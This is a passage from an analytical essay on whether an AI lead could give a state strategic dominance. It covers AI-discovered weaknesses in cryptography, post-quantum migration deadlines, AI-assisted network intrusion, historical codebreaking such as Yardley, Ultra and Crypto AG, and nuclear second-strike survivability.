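A panel of 21 outside cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, saw the results before publication. It called the attack "galactic", a term for an algorithm that is better in theory but needs too much computation to run. It estimated that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations, or about 1 followed by 301 zeros, even against the weakest version of the standards. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) adds that the quantum computer would need more atoms than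 the observable universe contains. The panel found no new attack for ordinary computers, and no quantum improvement against lattices with less internal structure. The other three papers support the security of lattice methods. Anthropic still said it had become less confident in the long-term security of structured lattices. The panel expects researchers to improve the attack but does not know whether they can ever make it practical.

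The panel recommended continuing to adopt the new standards. One of its members, Daniele Micciancio, said organisations that stopped would keep using methods such as RSA, which take far fewer quantum resources to break (The Free Press Journal's *NSA Urges Faster Shift To Post-Quantum Cryptography Amid AI-Driven Encryption Concerns*). The panel also encouraged hybrids, which combine methods based on different mathematics so that an attacker has to break both.

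The proofs still need checking. Anthropic published versions in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify each step. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but someone has to check that the statement matches the paper's claim, and Martin reports that only AI models have done so. A cryptographer's blog post, *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), had raised this problem in July, when Anthropic announced two earlier attacks by its Claude Mythos Preview model, one on HAWK, a proposed signature method that nobody had yet deployed, and one on a reduced version of AES, the standard cipher for scrambling content. Anyone could check the HAWK attack by running it on a weaker version of the scheme and seeing whether it recovered the keys. A claimed speed-up to an attack that no existing machine can run is much harder to test, and this matters because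 models are better at producing plausible results than correct ones.

On 2 December the NSA advised operators of America's most sensitive military and intelligence systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum encryption. It said several AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use, and that these, together with quantum computing, posed a "significant threat". The same day the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the White House's cyber office said jointly that recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The NSA's guidance does not describe any algorithm as broken (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). A US official said the NSA's warning concerned a different discovery from the one in Anthropic's papers (Wall Street Journal text in Hindustan Times, *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade,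 Citing AI and Quantum Advances*).

That evening eight technology companies, including Google, Apple and Microsoft, called on organisations to switch as soon as possible. Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, said he had been briefed and that it was "a big deal". The Irish Times' *‘Do not ignore this’* (2026), a Reuters report, could not reconcile the two official assessments. Both can be true, because a weakness that takes years to exploit, or that threatens only a few targets, could be significant without being both immediate and widespread. The NSA was also addressing a different audience, people who protect secrets for decades and buy equipment that is hard to update, while the joint statement had to reassure everyone with a bank account. This reading is an inference that nobody outside can test without knowing what the companies found.

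Two days later Google and Mozilla, which make the Chrome and Firefox browsers, said they were moving away from P-256, a widely used elliptic curve. CNA's *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning* reports that slightly more than half of the website certificates issued in November contained a P-256 key. Several cryptographers had named P-256 as a likely subject of the NSA's warning. Mozilla said it had no inside information, so its decision is not independent evidence of a weakness, and the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi saw no sign that the browser makers believed in a practical break. The NSA's guidance also allows larger, 3,072-bit RSA keys as a stopgap for systems that cannot yet switch, which suggests that the agency does not think RSA has been broken.

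On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography protecting the internet while testing unreleased models "in recent months". They said the discoveries had prompted the NSA's warning, but did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards or pose an immediate threat to the public. They did not name the affected methods. *OpenAI and Anthropic Confirm Their AI Models Found Weaknesses in Internet Encryption* (Faisal, 2026) quotes them as saying that they have restricted access to the findings and will not publish their methods or exact discovery dates. As of 6 December, nobody had publicly disclosed a break of any deployed encryption standard.

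The companies benefit from looking powerful and responsible, so their statement alone would be weak evidence. The expensive changes they and others are making are better evidence. ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that both companies are bringing their migration forward by several years, to the first half of 2027.

Who learned of the findings first may matter more for premise 2 than the mathematics. The companies told the American government first and consulted it on "what to disclose and when", as *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) also reports. The NSA, which both defends American networks and intercepts foreign communications, therefore learned of weaknesses in internet cryptography before other countries knew they existed. There is no public evidence that it used them to read anything, but an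 AI lead could in this way give one state access that others lack, at least for a time.

### Post-quantum migration and its deadlines

Replacing old encryption was government policy before these disclosures. President Trump signed an order on it in June 2026, and the NSA announced further measures on 1 October (NSA's *News & Highlights* (2026)). The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026) applies the order's 2030 and 2031 deadlines to high-value assets, and agencies have until 2035 for the rest. Otto's *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) therefore overstates the change when it says the order moved the federal deadline for finishing from 2035 to 2030. The British timeline in Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* also ends in 2035.

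| Date | Step | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | New US national security purchases must use quantum-resistant methods | Otto |
| After 15 March 2027 | Chrome shows a full-page warning for certificates made with P-256 | CNA |
| First half of 2027 | OpenAI and Anthropic finish moving their own systems | ABC News |
| 2028 | Large British organisations have a plan ready | Infosecurity Magazine |
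| End of 2030 | High-value US federal systems switch their key agreement | MeriTalk |
| End of 2031 | The same systems switch their signatures | MeriTalk |
| 2035 | Remaining US federal systems and British organisations finish | MeriTalk, Infosecurity Magazine |

It makes sense to switch key agreement before signatures, because only key agreement protects today's traffic from being decrypted later. The web is well ahead of these dates. By Martin's figures, ML-KEM protects about 70 per cent of the browser traffic reaching Cloudflare, usually in a hybrid with an older method. Equipment is slower to change. Some devices have the old method built into their hardware, and MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reports the NSA's warning that owners may have to replace them. A foreign ministry's radios might therefore stay exposed for years after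 its web browsing is safe.

AI may also shorten the time available. A paper published on 23 November described how AI-assisted optimisation could make a quantum attack on 2,048-bit RSA more efficient, according to Infosecurity Magazine. If the attack can run on a smaller quantum computer, it may become possible earlier than the people who set these dates assumed.

### Breaking into devices and networks

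Intruders can take control of a system by exploiting mistakes in its software, which requires no advance in mathematics. AI models have become good at finding these mistakes. Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 to selected users only, because its hacking skills could do harm if misused. The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks* reports that OpenAI has since announced models with similar abilities.

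In June Senator Mark Warner said General Rudd, who leads both US Cyber Command and the NSA, had told him that Mythos broke into almost all of their classified systems within hours. According to IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*, this was an authorised test on government networks, and the NSA has published no statement. Warner's account is second-hand, and he was using it to argue for more testing of new models. It also leaves out what access the testers started with, and getting into a classified network from outside is much harder than moving around inside one. If the claim is roughly right, it suggests that foreign governments' networks are vulnerable too, and that America's are vulnerable to anyone with a comparable model.

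The Financial Times reported that the NSA is using Mythos for offensive cyber operations and that Anthropic has placed about half a dozen engineers at the agency to adapt the model and support its use. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops*, which relays that report, says the model could be used to break into networks in China or Iran and that it is unclear whether the engineers take part in active operations. Politico, citing three unnamed people, reported that Rudd had set up a task force to work out how to deploy commercial models safely on the most highly classified networks. These reports make it plausible that the NSA uses AI to get into foreign systems, but they don't state how many systems it has entered or what it has read there.

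Intrusion is also harder to scale than tapping a cable. A tap can run unnoticed for years, but an intruder has to run software on someone else's machine, where a defender may find it. One discovery can expose the same tool everywhere it is in use. Each phone an agency breaks into adds another chance of being caught, so it may do better to enter a few hundred well-chosen phones than a million. Those few hundred often hold years of messages in readable form.

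### Repair and the time before it

The usual reply to these worries is that defenders can use the same models. A software maker has the source code and can search for flaws before release, while an attacker often has to work from the finished product. Each flaw the maker repairs is closed to all attackers at once. This is a good argument about the long run, but a defender has to find the flaw, write a repair and get it onto every machine, and AI speeds up some of these steps more than others.

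Suppose a flaw affects the phones of 10,000 officials. An attacker finds it today, the maker releases a fix after 30 days, and each week half of the phones that are still vulnerable install it. The phones are exposed for a total of 300,000 phone-days before the release and about 100,000 after it. If AI helps the maker release the fix in three days, the total drops from about 400,000 to about 130,000. Most of the remaining exposure comes from slow installation, which better bug-finding does not speed up.

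During that interval, whoever found the flaw first and kept quiet has the advantage. This favours a government that can use the best models before others have them, especially if a rival's defenders have to wait for general release. Anthropic has estimated that tools comparable to Mythos could be widely available within six to 24 months, so any one lead may be short, but each new model could create another. Publishing a fix also helps weaker attackers, who can compare the old software with the new to find the flaw and use it against people who have not updated. Organisations with small budgets stay exposed longest. Chris Hickman of the security company Keyfactor makes the same point about changing encryption and expects critical infrastructure to struggle most.

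Repairs and new encryption also can't protect messages that an intruder has already copied or traffic that someone has already recorded. Suppose a rival records a message that a ministry sends in December 2026 and needs to keep secret for 20 years. The ministry finishes moving to new encryption at the end of 2030, but the rival gets a working attack on the old method in 2036. The rival can then read the message ten years before it stops being sensitive, and the ministry could have done nothing after sending it to prevent this. CBS News quotes Philip Reiner, head of the Institute for Security and Technology, as saying that data adversaries have already stolen is now on "an even tighter clock".

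To read another country's past communications, a state needs recordings of the encrypted traffic as well as a way to break the encryption. A state that leads in AI has nothing from 2026 to decrypt if it never tapped the right cable, and a state that is years behind may have a large archive. If a weakness in the old encryption becomes public after most governments have switched to new encryption, it will be most useful to the states with the largest archives, whether or not they have the best AI.

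## What reading a rival's messages is worth

Premise 3 is that knowing the content of a rival's communications yields large gains. Several governments have read their rivals' messages, and in a few cases enough records survive to compare what they read with what they gained. The best-documented diplomatic case is a naval conference held a century ago.

### The Washington Naval Conference

In November 1921 the United States, Britain, Japan and other powers met in Washington to halt an expensive race to build battleships. Herbert Yardley, a former State Department code clerk, was running a small codebreaking office in New York that he later called the American Black Chamber. Telegraph companies gave it copies of foreign cables. An in-house NSA history, *The Many Lives of Herbert O. Yardley*, says his staff of fourteen produced several thousand translations during the conference. The U.S. Army's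 *Military Intelligence* gives a figure of nearly 5,000.

Markle (1985), in *Signals Intelligence and the Washington Naval Conference*, compared the intercepted Japanese cables with what the American Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, did at each stage. They helped Hughes even before the conference opened. Britain and Japan were allies, and he feared they would work together against him. When Britain proposed a preliminary meeting in London, the cables showed that Tokyo was confused by the idea and mainly wanted to avoid taking sides. Hughes insisted on a single conference in Washington, and Britain gave way in August.

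On 12 November he proposed a ten-year halt to building capital ships, the largest warships, and named 30 American, 23 British and 25 Japanese ships for scrapping. This would have left the three fleets in a ratio of 10:10:6. The Japanese delegation, under Admiral Kato Tomosaburo, asked for 7 instead of 6. The cables suggested that this demand had started with the delegation rather than in Tokyo. On 28 November Tokyo sent Kato its instructions, which Yardley's office decoded on 2 December. They told him to avoid a clash with Britain and America, and set out four positions in order of preference:

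1. A ratio of 10:7.
2. A ratio of 10:6.5.
3. A ratio of 10:6, with Japan keeping its new battleship *Mutsu* in place of an older ship, and an agreement to reduce or freeze fortifications in the Pacific.
4. Hughes's original 10:6, which Kato was to avoid if possible.

Hughes refused to change the ratio, and by 12 December Japan had accepted 10:6. Japan kept the *Mutsu*, and the Americans and British kept or built other ships to compensate. The three powers also agreed to freeze fortifications on many of their Pacific islands, including Guam and the Philippines. This outcome was close to Tokyo's third position, so Hughes got his ratio without forcing Japan to the last position in its instructions. The final treaty allowed the United States 525,000 tons of capital ships and Japan 315,000. At 10:7 Japan would have had 367,500 tons. The difference of 52,500 tons equals one and a half battleships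 of the largest size the treaty permitted.

How much of this Hughes owed to Yardley is disputed. Yardley, a keen poker player, said that stud poker is "not a very difficult game after you see your opponent's hole card". *The Many Lives of Herbert O. Yardley* largely takes his side. Markle thinks the decrypts mostly confirmed a plan Hughes had already made, since Hughes kept the same aims throughout. Hughes had other sources. By 23 November, nine days before Yardley's office decoded the instructions, his ambassador in Tokyo had concluded that there was no reason to make Kato great concessions. Munson, a US Navy officer, says American officials in Tokyo telegraphed more than a thousand pages of reports a month.

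Hughes's consistency is weak evidence on whether the decrypts mattered, because a negotiator who knows the other side will give in has no reason to change course. On 1 December Arthur Balfour, who led the British delegation, apparently feared that the ratio might wreck the conference. Without the cable decoded the next day, Hughes might have come to share that fear and settled for 6.5. The NSA's *The Black Chamber* (2021) calls the decrypts of "mixed importance", because some arrived late and covered what newspapers had already printed, but it credits them with helping to bring Japan down to its minimum.

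The fortifications show another use of intercepts. Senators had told the American delegation that Congress would not pay for new bases in the Pacific, so Hughes gave up little by promising not to build them. The cables showed how much Tokyo wanted that promise, so he could offer it in return for Japan's acceptance of the ratio, and Japan was glad to have it.

### What followed Yardley's book

The State Department withdrew its money in 1929, and Yardley lost his job. In 1931 he published *The American Black Chamber*, which described his methods and the conference decrypts. It became a bestseller in Japan as well as America, according to a book review published by the CIA. Japanese newspapers wrote of treachery. Critics blamed the foreign minister, Baron Shidehara, who had been ambassador in Washington during the conference and had not changed the code. A Japanese diplomat told an American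 attaché that his government had already suspected someone was reading its messages, and could not understand why Yardley had confirmed it.

The Foreign Ministry asked to buy 138 copies of the book for its embassies and soon began replacing its hand-worked codes with cipher machines. The US Navy reported in October 1931 that it could no longer follow a foreign navy's activity as it had before, and that recovering the new systems would take all its codebreakers at least two years. American codebreakers later solved Japan's diplomatic machines, including the difficult one they called Purple, which took them 18 months. *The Impact of Herbert O. Yardley* (Nedved, 2023) quotes the codebreaker Frank Rowlett's view that the disclosure "helped us a lot more than it hurt us", because it pushed the United States to improve its own ciphers.

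The bargain lasted about 15 years. Many Japanese naval officers believed their country needed 70 per cent of American strength and never accepted 60, and Japan left the treaty system in 1936. They would have resented the ratio even if Yardley had written nothing. But an agreement that gives a government little more than the least it will accept has few defenders at home, so a hard bargain may not last.

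### A bargaining example

Suppose states A and B have 100 units to divide. A makes one offer, and if B refuses it, A gets nothing. B's lowest acceptable share is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and A doesn't know it. If A offers x, B accepts with probability x/100, and A then keeps 100 − x. A therefore expects x(100 − x)/100, which is highest at x = 50, where it equals 25. B accepts that offer half the time and then gets on average 25 more than its minimum, so its expected gain is 12.5.

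If A can read B's minimum, it offers exactly that. When B would accept 30, A keeps 70 instead of 50. When B would accept no less than 80, A offers 80 and keeps 20, where before there would have been no deal. A now expects to keep 50 on average, and B gains nothing. Half of A's extra 25 would otherwise have gone to B, and the other half comes from deals that would otherwise have failed.

Reading B's messages thus gives A the whole surplus, meaning everything left after B gets its minimum, but doesn't lower that minimum. If B will walk away from anything below 90, even perfect intelligence gets A only 10. To get more, A has to make refusal worse for B, which requires threats, sanctions or force.

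The example also shows why Yardley's contribution is hard to measure. Suppose A's diplomats are good enough to tell which quarter of the range contains B's minimum, but no more. A's best offers then bring in about 39, which already captures more than half of the gain from perfect knowledge. Codebreaking would add only another 11. Hughes, with his ambassador's reports, was probably in a similar position.

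| What A believes about B's minimum | A expects | B's expected gain over its minimum | Lost because there is no deal |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing beyond the range | 25 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Which quarter of the range it is in | 39.1 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
| The exact figure | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| A planted figure 20 too high | 32 | 18 | 0 |

In the last row, B knows that A is reading its messages and overstates its minimum by 20 units, capped at 100. A believes the false figure and pays it. Both still do better than they would if A had no intelligence. But if B exaggerates by more than about 29 units, A would do better to ignore the intercepts and offer 50. If A were sensible, it would become suspicious long before that, and then even true messages would lose their value.

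Real negotiations usually cover more than one issue, so reading a rival's messages can leave the rival better off too. Nedved describes a dispute over Yap, a Pacific island where several undersea cables met. Yardley's office learned that Japan would give the Americans the cable rights they wanted if they accepted its control of the island. As with the fortifications, the intercepts revealed a trade that suited both governments. Reading a rival's private opinions can also do damage. A writer quoted by Markle blamed the breakdown of talks between Britain and Turkey at Lausanne on intercepted Turkish messages that insulted the British foreign secretary.

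### Zimmermann, Ultra, Midway and Crypto AG

In January 1917 the German foreign minister, Arthur Zimmermann, instructed his envoy in Mexico to propose an alliance if the United States entered the First World War. Under the proposal, Mexico would recover Texas, New Mexico and Arizona. British codebreakers in Room 40 of the Admiralty read the telegram, and Britain passed it to the Americans. Newspapers printed it on 1 March, Zimmermann admitted two days later that it was genuine, and Congress declared war in April. Historians disagree about how much the telegram contributed to that decision. Germany had resumed unrestricted submarine attacks on 1 February and was sinking American ships, so the United States might well have entered the war anyway.

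Ultra was the Allied name for intelligence from high-grade enemy ciphers in the Second World War, above all those of the German Enigma machine. It revealed U-boat movements and Rommel's supply shortages in North Africa, and gave warning of a German counter-attack in Normandy in August 1944. Harry Hinsley, a Bletchley Park veteran and the official historian of British intelligence, thought it had shortened the war by two to four years, though his estimate depends on guesses about how the war would have gone without it. Markle notes that much of the time Ultra only confirmed what commanders already thought. The British commander Lord Gort, for example, had planned his 1940 retreat to Dunkirk before he received the Ultra information that some writers credited with prompting it.

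In the spring of 1942 the Americans knew that Japan would attack a place its signals called "AF". Arena Magazine's *Always Listening* (2026), an essay by a former Marine signals intelligence officer, recounts how they identified it. They had Midway Island broadcast an uncoded message that its freshwater plant had broken down, and soon read a Japanese report that AF was short of water. When the Japanese attacked Midway in June, American carriers were waiting. Japan lost four carriers and the United States lost one. Historians still argue over how much to credit the codebreakers, and how much to credit chance and a Japanese plan that scattered its ships. But it is hard to see how the Americans would have been in the right place without the intercepts.

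Midway also qualifies the bargaining lesson. A state that wins battles through better intelligence weakens its rival, which may later have to accept worse terms. But the intelligence was useful at Midway only because the United States had carriers and aircraft with which to act on it.

Crypto AG is the closest precedent for the lasting, wide-ranging access assumed in the argument about AI. The Swiss company sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries. In 1970 the CIA and the West German intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought it and had many of the machines rigged so they could read the messages. The BND left in the early 1990s, and the CIA sold the business in 2018. The Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF revealed the arrangement in 2020 from internal CIA and BND histories. By the CIA's account, these machines at times supplied about 40 per cent of the foreign government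 messages that the NSA decoded.

The Americans could listen to Egypt's delegation reporting home during the Camp David talks of 1978, and they passed Argentine messages to Britain during the Falklands War of 1982. They also read Iranian messages while Iran held American diplomats hostage from 1979 to 1981, but the hostages were still held for 444 days. The Soviet Union and China never bought the machines, so half a century of reading much of the world's messages gave the United States little direct view of its two main rivals. The value of the rest is hard to judge, because most public accounts come from agencies describing their own success, and historians can study few of the decisions that the intercepted messages influenced.

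### Warnings missed and disbelieved

Before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941, the Americans were reading its diplomatic messages and knew that talks were about to collapse. But the Japanese government hadn't told its own diplomats about the attack. The military plans were in naval messages, most of which the Americans could not yet read. According to a study published by the US Navy's Naval History and Heritage Command, a shortage of codebreakers and Japanese linguists, rivalry between the services and a misplaced concentration on diplomatic traffic postponed a full effort against the naval codes, with "fatal consequences".

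Better automated analysis could remove much of that shortage. It could also shorten delays like those of 1921, when some decrypted messages reached Hughes two weeks after Tokyo sent them. It might have drawn attention to a message of September 1941 in which Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to report which ships were in which part of Pearl Harbor. American officers translated it in October but did not see it as a sign of an attack. The request stands out in hindsight, but Japanese consulates were reporting on ships in many ports at the time, so a model would have had to identify what made this request more important than the others.

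In 1973 Israel had good intelligence, but it contradicted the military intelligence directorate's firm belief that Egypt would not attack until it had Soviet aircraft able to challenge Israel's air force. Arena Magazine reports that Israel had secretly attached listening devices to Egyptian communications the year before, but normally kept them switched off to avoid discovery. As Egyptian and Syrian forces gathered, the directorate's head, Eli Zeira, refused to turn the devices on. He eventually allowed a ten-hour test, which picked up nothing unusual, and had them switched off again. Egypt and Syria attacked on 6 October.

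Israel could have had an AI system make the best case for an imminent attack every morning, with no career at risk. Zeira could still have rejected that case, and he had some reason to. In May 1973 Israel had called up reserves at great cost after a similar alarm, and no attack came. If an adviser warns of war every month, people will have stopped listening by the time it is right. No analysis could have recovered what the devices missed while they were off.

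Intercepted messages can also make a harmless event look like a threat. In November 1983 NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer. Soviet listeners picked up unusual coded traffic and radio silences, and their leaders took some military precautions. Arena Magazine says the world came close to nuclear war, but historians disagree about how seriously Moscow took the danger. More intercepts might not have reassured Soviet leaders, because realistic exercises are meant to sound like real operations.

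### Using intelligence without revealing the source

A government that acts on an intercept may show its rival that it is listening. Britain faced this problem with the Zimmermann telegram, which had travelled partly on an American diplomatic cable. Giving the text to the United States could have revealed to Germany that its code was broken, and to the Americans that Britain was reading their cables. The codebreakers waited for weeks and obtained a second copy from the telegraph office in Mexico City, so that the leak would appear to have come from there. During the Second World War, the Allies often sent an aircraft to "discover" an enemy convoy that Ultra had already located. When no such cover was available, they sometimes did not use the information.

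The bargaining example gives a rough idea of what A would lose by exposing its source. If A expects to read B's minimum in 20 more negotiations, each worth an extra 25 units, the source is worth 500. Using it to gain 100 units in another dispute is a mistake if that exposes it. Even ordinary use carries a risk, since B will wonder why A always offers exactly the least B would accept. A may sometimes have to offer more to hide what it knows.

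More capable analysis could help a government hide that it reads a rival's messages, for instance by finding the same fact in satellite images or public records that it can cite instead. It could also make exposure more likely by letting an agency act on ten thousand intercepts a year instead of ten. That is too many to prepare a cover story for each, and acting on them leaves a pattern that a rival can look for with its own AI.

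Some governments keep using a cipher system even after they have reason to suspect it. In 1986 President Reagan publicly cited intercepted Libyan messages as proof of Libya's part in the bombing of a Berlin nightclub. In 1992 Iran arrested a Crypto AG salesman and held him for nine months. Several customers suspended or cancelled their contracts, but according to the CIA's history Iran soon resumed buying the machines. Replacing all of a government's cipher machines is expensive, and the officials who chose the old ones have to admit a mistake.

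Others react quickly or never send the message at all. Germany added a fourth rotor to the Enigma machines on its Atlantic U-boats in February 1942, and the Allies could hardly read their traffic for the next ten months. The Japanese carriers that attacked Pearl Harbor kept radio silence on the way there, so a faster reader would have had nothing to read from them. A fleet can manage without its radios for two weeks, but a foreign ministry that stops writing to its embassies for fear of interception can no longer tell them what to do. Even the suspicion that someone is listening can therefore benefit the listener.

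## Whether an advantage can become dominance

Premise 4 is that rivals cannot offset the leader's gains in time. In the earlier bargaining example, A needed threats or force to make B accept less than its minimum. If B has nuclear weapons, A can threaten B freely only if A has no reason to fear retaliation. The case for dominance therefore depends largely on whether an AI lead could make a rival's nuclear weapons useless.

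### The strongest route from knowledge to dominance

Suppose country A can read most of country B's ordinary communications. Missile crews call home, depots order spare parts, and a naval base books tugs before a submarine sails. None of these messages gives a position, but A's software can combine them with satellite images and radio signals to narrow down where each launcher and submarine might be. A also breaks into the networks that carry B's launch orders and learns how to delay those orders. It uses AI models to work through B's possible responses and plan a counter to each. AI also does much of the work of designing better sensors, missiles and interceptors, and A can pay for them because AI has enlarged its economy.

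At the end of this process, A could destroy most of B's nuclear forces, block the orders to the rest and shoot down whatever B still managed to launch. A might never have to attack, because if both governments believed A could do this, B would have to give way on anything that mattered enough to A.

The steps reinforce each other. A delayed order gives A more time to find the launchers it missed, and interceptors can shoot down missiles from a few that escape. But intercepted communications help mainly with finding the weapons and getting into the networks. A still needs the missiles, sensors and interceptors, so a country that leads only in reading other countries' messages would fall well short of dominance.

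### How second-strike forces survive

Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) consider the threat of such retaliation central to why the United States and the Soviet Union never fought a total war. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace analyzed in detail how AI might affect this capability. They argue that while it lasts, even a country with a large AI lead cannot dictate to a nuclear-armed rival on the issues the rival cares about most.

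Economic superiority has not so far let the United States dominate nuclear-armed rivals. By Winter-Levy's figures, the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, and the United States and South Korea together have a thousandfold advantage over North Korea. Yet Washington has not been able to impose its will on either rival when the survival of its regime or control of its territory is at stake. On such issues, the weaker side can threaten steps that raise the risk of nuclear war, and the outcome depends more on which side is willing to run that risk than on which is stronger. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, however, so an AI leader might come to dominate many of the others, especially those without a nuclear-armed ally, and still be unable to dominate Russia or China.

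Lalwani describes three ways to remove a second-strike capability. An attacker could destroy all the weapons at once (what strategists call a splendid first strike), disable the command networks, or build missile defences good enough to stop the retaliatory strike.

Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Radar barely penetrates seawater, sound bends and fades over long distances, and modern submarines are so quiet that they have occasionally collided with each other. AI could combine faint evidence from sonar, magnetic detectors that sense a steel hull, and radar satellites that look for wakes on the surface. The other side could jam the sensors or play recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. Winter-Levy cites a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 more years. But he also points out that from the 1960s to the 1980s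 the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. A rival can therefore fall behind for years, though even in that period the US Navy could not have found every Soviet submarine.

China and Russia also put missiles on large trucks. AI is better suited to finding these, because much of the work is sorting images and signals that the United States probably already holds. In most unclassified studies, the attacker bombards the whole area where the truck could be. If a truck drives at 50 kilometres an hour and A last saw it an hour ago, that area is about 7,900 square kilometres. If A saw it six minutes ago, the area is about 79 square kilometres. Faster analysis can therefore greatly reduce the number of warheads A needs. The same geometry helps B, because doubling a truck's speed quadruples the area.

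The American nuclear command system consists of more than 150 systems. Some countries' command bunkers are 700 metres underground, where even a direct nuclear hit might not destroy them, so better intelligence about their location is of little use. Winter-Levy thinks cyberattack is the most plausible way for AI to make a difference. But an intruder would probably need to stay inside the network for a long time, and if the target country discovered the intrusion, it might conclude that a nuclear attack was about to begin. Even cutting off the country's leaders might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a letter that may contain the prime minister's orders in case Britain has been destroyed. The Soviet Union had a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, that was supposed to retaliate automatically if its leaders were dead.

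A missile defence has less than 30 minutes to destroy warheads travelling at about 20 times the speed of sound. AI could help predict the warheads' paths and tell them from decoys, but B can hide or falsify the test data the software would learn from. Winter-Levy says the United States is considering spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. Even a perfect missile defence would not stop a nuclear torpedo or a bomb smuggled into a port.

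### The odds of destroying every launcher

Suppose B has 100 launchers, and A has a 0.99 probability of finding and destroying each one. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that A destroys all of them is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent, and on average one launcher survives. At a probability of 0.999, the chance of destroying them all rises to about 90 per cent. For a 99 per cent chance, A could miss only about one launcher in 10,000. No single missile is that reliable. If each missile had a 90 per cent chance of success, A would need four for every launcher, even if it knew exactly where each launcher was.

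Independence is a strong assumption. Suppose A finds the launchers through one network of satellites and software, which works 99 per cent of the time and otherwise misses everything. Each launcher still has a 1 per cent chance of surviving, and the average number of survivors is still one, but A now has a 99 per cent chance of destroying them all and a 1 per cent chance of facing all 100. A government that thinks even one surviving launcher would be a catastrophe should find this gamble much more attractive than the first.

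| Assumption | Chance that none survives | Average number of survivors |
|---|---:|---:|
| 100 launchers, 0.99 each, independent | 37% | 1 |
| 100 launchers, 0.999 each, independent | 90% | 0.1 |
| 200 launchers, 0.999 each, independent | 82% | 0.2 |
| 100 launchers, 0.99 each, all found or all missed | 99% | 1 |
| 100 launchers, 0.999 each, with a 5% chance that B has fooled the whole system | 86% | 5 |

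A shared network on B's side is also a weakness. If all 100 launchers wait for orders over one network, and A has a 99 per cent chance of disabling it for long enough, the surviving crews will probably never receive an order. In the first row of the table, the chance of any retaliation would fall from 63 per cent to 0.6 per cent. B can repair much of this easily. If ten of the 100 crews have orders to fire when they lose contact, A has to destroy those ten as well, and the chance of retaliation rises to about 10 per cent.

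A also has no good way to learn which row of the table applies to it. To be 95 per cent sure that it misses fewer than one launcher in 1,000, it would need about 3,000 independent trials in a row without a miss. It can practise tracking trucks in peacetime and check its guesses against later photographs, but it cannot practise sinking B's submarines. If it tested its malware on B's real command network, B might mistake the test for the start of a war. Winter-Levy therefore expects an attacker to rely on models of the target, which are only as good as the attacker's knowledge of some of the most secret networks in the world. Intercepted manuals and network diagrams would improve those models, but B may have planted some of them.

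Lalwani imagines an adviser telling the American president that an AI system knows with complete certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons are. The president would have to decide whether to trust this claim enough to launch hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons. The last row of the table shows how doubt about the whole system limits the chance of success. If the president thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that China has fooled the system, the chance of success cannot exceed 95 per cent, however accurate the system is when it works.

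Strategists disagree about how much of an enemy's nuclear arsenal an attack must destroy to be worthwhile. Many academics hold that destroying 90 per cent of Russia's or China's weapons would be pointless, because the remaining 10 per cent would still devastate the United States. Supporters of "damage limitation", which has long been American policy, think losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. On their view, A could gain bargaining power from AI long before it could disarm B completely, because its threats to escalate would become more believable. The argument for dominance is therefore easier to make if they are right.

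### Cheaper weapons and the cost of defence

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) makes the best technical case on the other side. Pimpale argues that a disarming strike has always been physically possible but too expensive, and that AI could make it affordable by the mid-2030s. Radar satellites could look for submarine wakes, satellites with lasers could detect submarines up to 200 metres down in clear weather, and underwater drones could follow any that were found. Tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit could shoot down the missiles that survived the strike. More accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads, which he estimates might reduce the death toll from millions to tens of thousands. He thinks this would weaken the taboo against using nuclear weapons.

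His argument depends on the cost-exchange ratio, the amount one side has to spend to cancel out a dollar spent by the other. In his example, B can build another missile for $1 million and A needs a $10 million interceptor to stop it, so A cannot win a spending contest. If AI cuts the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while B's missile still costs $1 million, B becomes the side that cannot win.

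This example assumes a hundredfold drop in A's costs, but Pimpale forecasts a drop of about tenfold. That would bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same price as the missile, and B could regain the advantage with decoys. Even tenfold looks ambitious on his own evidence. At the two American launch companies he examines, research, development and overheads make up between roughly half and 70 per cent of spending. If AI did all of that work for nothing, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. To reach ten, it would also have to remove about 70 to 80 per cent of the remaining cost of production. Pimpale gives reasons to think some of this is possible. For example, a star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost more than $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand. But A would still have to build and launch tens of thousands of interceptors,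 and B could watch this happening.

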